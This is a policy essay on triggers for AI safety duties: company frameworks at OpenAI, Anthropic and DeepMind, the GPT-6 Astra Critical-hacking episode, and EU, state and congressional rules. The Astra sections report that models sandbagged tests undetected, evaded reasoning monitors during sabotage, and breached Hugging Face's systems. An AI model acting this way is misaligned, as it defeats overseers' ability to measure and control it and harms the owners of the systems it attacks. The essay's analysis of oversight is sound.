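**Stolen weights** are a danger as soon as a checkpoint is worth stealing, so security has to be ready before training reaches that point. The only indicators available early enough are the planned computing power and a forecast of the model's abilities. Anthropic's 2023 policy reflected this by separating the risks of using a model from the risks of merely having one. The necessary security could take years to build. In 2026 Anthropic cited a RAND report's judgement that it is "currently not possible" to stop the most capable hacking institutions when they make a theft a top priority. A trigger that fires when training ends therefore can't protect a model from them.

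**Accidents during development** can start when staff give an AI agent access to the company's systems. Internal deployment is the natural indicator, though what the agent is permitted to do matters more than the date. A company could require a review before allowing any agent to change important code or training data without a person's approval. This trigger can come fairly late and still work, because the company controls the permissions and can withhold them the same day.

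Preparing for **misuse by outsiders** involves two deadlines. A closed model's safeguards must be ready by its release, and everyone else's defences must be ready by the time an equally capable open model appears. A capability test before release can trigger work on both. Publishing the weights should be a separate decision, because the safeguards won't hold once the weights are public. Karnofsky sees a case for a rule that models past his tripwire stay closed, but adds that some risks could justify better security for a closed model without justifying the loss of an open model's benefits.

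**Job loss** depends on what employers do, so the useful indicators are adoption, hiring and wages. Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments suit a small number of discrete catastrophes and may not suit harms that build up over many small incidents. A government can respond after job loss starts, since payments still help people who have already lost work. But passing a law takes time, so a legislature could set an automatic rule for job loss caused by AI, similar to the one some American states use to pay unemployment benefits for longer when the unemployment rate passes a set level.

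**Dependence on AI in critical services** can be dangerous even when the AI is not very capable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that unreliable AI in critical infrastructure could cause deadly mistakes, and no capability threshold would detect this risk. A regulator could instead measure the share of hospitals or power companies that could not run for a day without a particular model, and require regular drills with the model switched off if that share passed, say, 10 percent.

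**Concentrated power** may come from a model that its owner never releases. In that case, release and adoption are useless as indicators. The best available indicators are internal deployment, the share of computing power a company spends on its own research, and the measured speed of that research. Someone outside the company also has to decide whether to raise the alarm, because otherwise the decision would fall to the executives with the most to gain.

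### Buying time and using it

Most of these actions change what a developer does with a model, but other proposals focus on preparing everyone else. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between when models first have a dangerous ability and when that ability is widely available. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For hacking, that could mean helping operators of power grids and water systems change their security practices, and for biology, it could mean screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as illustrations.

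She bases the idea on how costs change. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, but matching any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. What needed a giant computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Governments can hope to track the few companies that build the largest models, but to keep a fixed ability away from terrorists forever, they would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success.

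Toner wants to lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities, so that it starts earlier, and delaying open releases, so that it ends later. In the worked example, a forecast 90 days before staff first used the model would let defenders finish on day 180, well before the window opens. She concedes that the plan may fail if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive together. She also doesn't think it would help much against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that.

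*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, generalizes this idea. It distinguishes changing what AI systems can do from changing the society around them, treats adaptation as a cycle that must be repeated, and defines *resilience* as the capacity to adapt. A country might handle one threat well by luck, so how quickly it handled the next would be a better sign of resilience. In terms of the timing condition, resilience is a permanently shorter response time.

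Narayanan and Kapoor go further and would make resilience the centre of policy, with early restrictions as a rare exception. They make this case most fully in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that restricting access gains a few months at most, because open models follow the best closed ones within months. Extending that delay would require licences for open models and eventually control over what researchers may publish. The burden would fall on companies that make tools rather than the criminals who misuse them. And if the whole defence depends on keeping models scarce, a single advance that made training cheaper could defeat it.

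Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from computer security. Programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been free to download for years, and they became standard tools for defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. Governments have also overreached. The United States once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it, then gave up, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were rough, including a period when teenagers could bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and small public agencies are poorly defended today.

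Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. So even if AI takes decades to transform the economy, as they argue, defenders get no extra lead time against misuse. Whether a few months' delay is worth having remains in dispute, and the answer depends on how long defenders take to respond. In the worked example, delaying the open model by three months would move the window to between day 315 and day 405, and defenders who started on day 0 would finish before it opened instead of having an even chance of finishing in time. Narayanan and Kapoor think mild measures, such as voluntary tests before release, could give defenders useful time.

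A few months make no difference to slower defences. A hospital system that needed three years to replace its vulnerable equipment and started on day 0 would finish more than two years after the latest date for an open model. No trigger based on a working model could fire early enough, so the work would have to begin without one. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this approach for measures that would be useful however AI develops, including early-warning systems and legal protection for researchers. They acknowledge that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate and legislators to pay for it, and that the American government has so far done little of either. Triggers make most sense for measures too costly to take unless the danger is real, such as holding back a finished model.

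## Triggers in company safety policies

OpenAI published its first safety policy with triggers in December 2023. The most severe trigger fired for the first time in August 2026, while the company was developing GPT-6 Astra.

### OpenAI's two levels

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tracks an ability only if tests can measure it and it could cause severe harm, defined as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be immediate or beyond repair. This excludes job loss, for example, because it builds up gradually and governments can partly remedy it.

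Each ability has two thresholds. A model is *High* if it would significantly increase an existing danger and *Critical* if it would create an unprecedented one. In hacking, a model that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets is High. One way a model can reach Critical is by finding unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and writing working exploits for them, without human help.

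OpenAI has to put safeguards in place before it releases a model with High capability, but one with Critical capability needs them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. The company's policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

In OpenAI's policy, the main duty at the High level depends on a release milestone, while the duty at the Critical level depends on a capability milestone. Some High duties start before release. OpenAI must protect a High model against theft during development, and a model rated High in hacking needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before staff use it on a large scale. For self-improvement, the High level requires only stronger security.

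OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which protections a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

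### Astra, from 7 August to 3 September

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says staff concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and began monitoring the model wherever it worked as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

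OpenAI had another reason for caution. In July it had disclosed that a different unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

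The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into exploits, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests led by experts, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

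In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that OpenAI released the model on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow "in the coming days". At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. The first release came 27 days after the trigger fired.

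OpenAI was right to act on "cannot rule out". If it had waited for the 1 September confirmation, then for most of August the framework would have required only High-level protections while staff trained and tested a model that turned out to be Critical.

### How much the framework decided

The framework clearly delayed the release and stopped some internal work, but it is less clear whether it caused the two-week pause in training. On 18 August, OpenAI attributed its slowdown to both the July breach and Astra's test results. On 1 September, it wrote that the pause had followed the breach and that it had used the time to strengthen the systems in which it trains models. A company without a framework might also have paused after a breach to strengthen its systems.

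OpenAI also had to decide what "halt further development" meant. It stopped work that didn't meet the new security standard and postponed the largest run, but continued smaller training runs. Stopping everything would have stopped the safety research, which OpenAI prioritized when it moved work into more secure systems. Still, a reader of the framework in 2025 could reasonably have expected a complete halt.

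OpenAI had even more freedom over the safeguards. Its 2025 framework describes protections for High models in some detail, but for Critical models it only commits the company to specifying them later. So OpenAI worked out what a Critical model needed while it had one waiting for release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had raised a related objection, that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

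In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around Astra's safeguards, the model refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59 percent for Sol. Other filters back up those refusals, but the framework's main text gives no passing score that an outsider could use to judge the result.

OpenAI also relied on monitors that read the model's written reasoning, but it acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it could sometimes evade the monitors while carrying out sabotage. The framework requires the argument for a Critical model's safeguards to hold up against such abilities. OpenAI released the model anyway, because Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules without being pushed to, and because its evasion seemed mostly limited to tasks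 that need little reasoning. Both reasons are sensible, but they rest on the kind of testing that a model able to hide its abilities could defeat.

A Critical model needs safeguards during development, but OpenAI learned that Astra might be Critical by testing a version that already existed. Until then, it had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest, not every training and testing run in which a model used tools. During tests of its hacking ability, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI could have started earlier only by acting on a forecast. It did something similar in June 2025, when it described its preparations for models approaching the High threshold in biology.

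Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. No replacement appears to have come out by early December, but OpenAI has already changed its practice. Astra and similar models must undergo an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, before staff can use them, and a bad result can block internal use. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and defences against misuse and misbehaviour for external deployment. If the new framework adopts this arrangement, first internal use will become a separate trigger.

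### Anthropic's promise to pause

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic published the first policy of this type in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. The original Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of ability with sets of protections called *AI Safety Levels*. Anthropic would pause development and release if it could not put the next set of protections in place before a model reached the next level of ability.

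From the start, a footnote to the promise allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund write that many people nevertheless took the promise as binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

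Anthropic also changed its triggers in 2024, adding a threshold for AI that significantly advances AI development. If a model reached the original threshold for surviving and spreading without human help, this would now prompt more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its current security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger at that stage came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the model added little risk.

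By early 2026, Anthropic's models were close to meeting one trigger in its safety policy. Anthropic had promised to write an *affirmative case* if a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. This document would identify the most pressing risks from models with the wrong goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped both the threshold and the promise to pause.

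The timing looks bad. In Anthropic's defence, it had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the day of that decision. The public still got an argument about much the same danger, but the rule requiring Anthropic to make its case when a model gained a particular ability was gone.

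### Two reasons for dropping it

One reason, according to the policy, is that the danger depends on what every developer does. Suppose three companies have equally capable models and one stops for six months to build better protections. The other two take the lead, so the most capable models come from companies with weaker protections. The company that stopped has less influence and worse models to do safety research on. Anthropic wrote in February that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

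The other reason is that a company has a strong incentive not to declare a threshold crossed if it must then pause. Most test results near a threshold are ambiguous, so managers could avoid declaring it without lying, by choosing the more comfortable reading each time. The public would then have a false picture of the risk.

Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real but see several drawbacks to Anthropic's change. They think it makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have credibly signaled that the company thought the danger was serious, and might have pushed governments to act. They doubt that a report admitting high risk while justifying release would have the same effect. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. And if only regulation can solve the problem, they argue, Anthropic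 should by its own reasoning press harder for regulation than it has.

Their overall view is still favourable. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but that would have given it a reason to play down the extra risk. They think the best of the three options was to drop the promise, explain why and offer more information instead.

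The incentive problem affects any trigger that carries a burdensome duty, and Anthropic solved it by lightening the duty. Another solution is to have someone with nothing to lose make the declaration. Anthropic has moved a little in that direction by publishing outside reviews. These proved useful in November, when METR's review found that the company had plausibly crossed a threshold it had not declared. But Astra shows that a company will sometimes declare the more burdensome level itself. It probably helped that the declaration set OpenAI back four weeks and not a year.

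### What Anthropic's policy requires now

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in early December, according to the company. It covers both what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises at least its existing protections, which include filters on requests and controls on who gets exemptions. The policy lists security strong enough to stop most theft by states only as a recommendation for the industry.

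*Risk Reports* now serve much of the purpose that the promise to pause used to serve. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, explaining why it continues to develop and release its models. Each report must cover its public models, the riskier internal ones, and any internal model that does large-scale research with no human involvement. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly more risk of sabotage, or of speeding up AI research, than any model it has already analysed.

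The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its decision, not when staff first use the model. The rule also leaves out hacking. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skill, but under this rule the company could have kept the model secret indefinitely if it had judged the other risks ordinary. Version 3.0 removed the old policy's references to hacking, which had never been a formal category. The policy doesn't set a test that a model must pass before staff can use it, although Anthropic's August Risk Report describes a review before internal deployment.

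Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on competitors. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that meets its threshold for automated research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay for as long as it needs to make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument and it cannot yet do so itself. Neither condition is likely to hold in a close race between companies that keep their internal models secret, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether one does.

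Anthropic can still pause by choice, as the April 2026 version of its policy stated explicitly. In November the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The announcement came in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which has a section on Anthropic's "voluntary actions".

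Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it has now paused general release, contrary to what its critics feared. Such a pause need not stop training or internal use, so the gap between what Anthropic's staff and the public can use may grow. The pause is also voluntary, so the company can end it when it chooses.

Safety policies may later include a trigger based on the pace of AI development. In an October roadmap, Anthropic said that rules against releasing dangerous models may also need to address this pace. It plans to publish a framework on this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

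### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, they cover misuse (such as weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation) and AI that accelerates or automates AI research. The company runs early-warning tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels.

Once a model reaches a critical capability level, DeepMind reviews a *safety case* before releasing it to outsiders. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the company has reduced the risk to a manageable level. For advanced levels of AI research ability, the 2025 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added the same review before large-scale internal use, because a model that automates AI research can be dangerous even if it is never released.

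That trigger comes before release, but it is narrow. A small team could use the model before any review, and hacking ability alone leads to a review only before external release. A model like Astra would probably have reached DeepMind's staff without a safety case.

### A threshold that may come too late

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement has attracted more criticism than its level for hacking. A model reaches the self-improvement level if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it causes a generation's worth of improvement, such as that from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. The faster pace has to last for several months.

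*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this red line comes far too late. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would make 6 × 5 = 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it had to stop, which the post rounds to about three years. That estimate is low because it assumes that research jumps straight to five times its normal speed. If the pace instead rose steadily from one to five times normal over the year before, it would average three times normal, adding another 36 months of progress.

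OpenAI would spend the waiting period detecting that it had crossed the threshold, so that period is part of its response time. If progress is five times faster than normal, each month of waiting adds five months' worth of new abilities.

The post also criticizes OpenAI for never defining a leap between generations precisely enough for anyone to measure its length, and for naming no test for a superhuman researcher. It adds that self-improvement was the only tracked ability that no outside group evaluated for GPT-5.5, one of OpenAI's earlier 2026 models. It also objects that the framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system without similar ones. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the rival and conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk.

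OpenAI's caution has some merit, because a halt is the most demanding duty in the framework and a single good release could produce an apparent speed-up that soon fades. The High level for self-improvement also applies much earlier, when a model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. But the High level requires only better security, so nothing in the framework would slow the research between that level and the one that requires a halt.

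The post proposes halting when METR's time horizon reaches two months, and having an independent body make that judgement. Two months is about 340 hours of work, a little under five doublings from the 12 hours that Opus 4.6 reached in February 2026. If the horizon keeps doubling every three and a half months, as the post assumes, the halt would come about 17 months later, in mid-2027. Measuring a two-month horizon would be hard, because METR would need tasks that take people that long and enough people willing to do them. But outsiders could at least argue about a number, and an independent judge would help with any threshold.

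Anthropic set its threshold at twice the normal pace and can act when it expects that pace, without waiting for months of it. But crossing the threshold mainly obliges Anthropic to do more security research, log its AI development thoroughly and publish reports with outside review. OpenAI's duty is more drastic and applies later. Neither policy has an intermediate step, such as holding back the largest training run when research reaches twice its normal speed, although OpenAI took that kind of step for Astra.

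### Which event triggers which duty

The table compares OpenAI's published framework and its practice since Astra with version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

| Event | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model could help novices make biological or chemical weapons | Security during development, and misuse safeguards before release | Keep at least the existing protections | Safety case before release |
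| A model can automate serious hacking | The same, plus safeguards against misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | No threshold | Safety case before release |
| A model can break into many well-defended systems by itself | Halt development until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards | No threshold | Safety case before release |
| AI research runs at twice its normal pace because of AI | Security controls, if the model has reached High | Security projects, full logging and outside review of Risk Reports | Safety case before release and large-scale internal use, if the model has reached an advanced level |
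| AI research runs at five times its normal pace for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards | The same as at twice the pace | The same as at twice the pace |
| Staff start to use a new model | An alignment evaluation that can block use, since Astra | A published analysis within 30 days if Anthropic decides that the risk is significantly higher | No general duty |

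At all three companies, staff or executives decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if the trust that helps govern the company asks for one, or if a model has met the threshold for automated research and the public Risk Report omits information readers need to judge the risk. If Anthropic decides that no model has met that threshold, only the trust can require an outside review.

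## Triggers in law and public policy

Laws in the European Union, California and New York impose duties on developers based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which a developer can estimate before training begins. Most lawmakers have avoided judging whether a model has become dangerous, as company staff have to do. Developers must finish much of the required work by the time they release the model.

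### The European Union's AI Act

Article 51 of the EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or of learning that a model will pass it. Developers reserve computing power for large training runs well in advance, so this duty can begin before there is a model to test.

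Under the EU AI Act, a developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though its training compute exceeds the Act's threshold, and the European Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Its criteria include test results and, unusually for a safety law, adoption. The Act presumes a high impact on the European market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

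The developer must evaluate a designated or presumed model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

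The EU AI Act regulates models that a company *places on the market*, that is, makes available in the EU for the first time. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. The preamble also exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer that intends to sell a model therefore has to account for how it built the model, but one that keeps a model for its own research could probably use it for years with few or no obligations to the Commission.

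The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to have a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, and to submit a report on the model by the time they release it. Between those dates they must run lighter tests at trigger points they choose in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute or wider access. They must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built. This requirement comes closer than any other rule now in force to the forecasts Toner wants.

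The Code also gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach (including a model copying its own weights to an outside computer), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious damage to health or property.

### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, explains that developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. The law sets no particular safety standard, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

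Large developers must publish a safety framework. They must also publish a transparency report for each new model before or at its release. The framework must explain how the company assesses risks before using a model extensively in-house, including the risk that the model evades internal oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public doesn't see these summaries. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and sooner if someone is in imminent danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

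Mythos Preview illustrates how these dates work, assuming Anthropic used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. The framework had to cover the decision to let staff use the model extensively from 24 February 2026, and the transparency report was due on 7 April, when partners got access. On a three-month schedule, the summary of internal risks could have reached the state as late as 24 May, so officials might have learned about the model from the news first. The law would not have let them stop its internal use.

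SB 53 makes the company policies partly enforceable, because a large developer that breaks its published framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it. A developer that drops a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February, only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in March 2026 to bring it close to California's law. It uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. The original bill would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm,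 but the amendments removed that ban and left a duty to disclose.

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California may soon go further, since Governor Gavin Newsom recommended state-set baseline standards in November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that current proposals for emergency shutdowns, in California and in Congress, don't define what evidence would justify a shutdown.

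### Voluntary review in Washington

The only US federal trigger based on capability comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers of these models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

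The order starts the review 30 days before partners get access, which is earlier than the 30 days before public release that press reports described. For Mythos Preview, the government could have begun testing on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff started using the model and three months before the public could use a version of it. That is early for a release-based review, but it still leaves the first days of internal use uncovered, and the review would never begin if a company never planned a release.

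Developers can't train a model on a classified test, which removes one common reason to distrust a high score. But nobody outside the government can check whether the threshold is sensible. The White House finalised the framework in August but still hadn't published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Outsiders know what the government measures and who decides, but not the threshold or what follows from crossing it.

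It is also doubtful how voluntary the review is. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June because of a government export order. On 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked for the limit. The administration reportedly approved a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes that companies now need permission in practice, and warns that a president could use this requirement to favour friends or punish critics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to go slowly, but it would have found it hard to refuse the government two weeks after a rival had to switch off its newest models.

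A licensing system would need authorization from Congress to be lawful. The legal site Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory scheme without a basis in statute. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the government's test is still the part a workable mandatory system would need most.

In late September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord with the White House on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). On 3 December the two sides set its first deadlines, under which the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board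 reviews to follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). Calendar deadlines are unambiguous, and auditors hired now will be in place for later developments. But the 31 December deadline would stay the same even if a company crossed a dangerous capability threshold on 5 December.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that were under consideration in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in what triggers the regulator to act.

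Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on developer size and independent checks. The July version covered models above 10²⁶ operations, according to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Their developers would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the July bill, explains that a developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a safety framework, registration and a yearly audit. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

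Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. A company could not profit from a model until someone else had accepted its safety case, which gives the company a strong incentive to prepare a good one. But the bill's main requirement applies at release, so a company's staff could use a model as capable as Astra for months before anyone had to approve it.

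The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external use. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer sponsor it, and Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three bills. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the bill became law. This power would be limited to models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to a statement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

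The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to deal with the pace of AI research. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, and to keep a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on inputs would be far easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities, but it would slow progress less than it might seem. Suppose CAISI let training compute only double each year, instead of growing 4.2-fold as in Anthropic's 2024 estimate. If better methods kept multiplying effective compute by 8.4 each year, it would still grow 2 × 8.4 = 16.8-fold a year instead of 35.3-fold, and progress would run at ln 16.8 / ln 35.3 ≈ 79 percent of its old speed. The slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers need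 compute to find better methods, so CAISI would have to limit experiments as well as the largest training runs.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would not face its testing rules until July 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this wait the bill's biggest problem, and the bill's focus on pace is a good argument for a shorter delay.

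Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence. His bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, according to the magazine Reason, which argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI already in use. The precursor traits have the same purpose as the buffers in company policies, since a ban on superintelligence alone would apply only once somebody had built it. But ordinary systems are more likely to have traits that appear early, and a mistaken ban does much more harm than an unnecessary test.

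Other bills would only gather information. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems research and develop their own successors. Regulators would need measurements of this kind before they could enforce the SAFE AI Act's limits on pace.

None of these bills has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

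| Measure | Event that starts the duty | Duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training passes 10²⁵ operations, or will | Notify the Commission within two weeks | In force |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Release in the EU | Safety framework two weeks before, model report by release | In force; the Code is voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Release | Transparency report | In force |
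| California SB 53 | Internal use by a large developer | Risk summary to the state, usually every three months | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | A serious incident | Report within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Executive order | A high score on a classified hacking test | Optional government access up to 30 days before partners | In operation, details unpublished |
| White House accord | 31 December 2026 | Hire outside auditors | Nonbinding |
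| FRONTIER Act | Developer's compute, revenue and spending (July version) | Reports, framework, audits | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | Planned release | Obtain approval | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Planned internal or external use | Government testing, possible limits on pace | Discussion draft |

### Measures that wait for use

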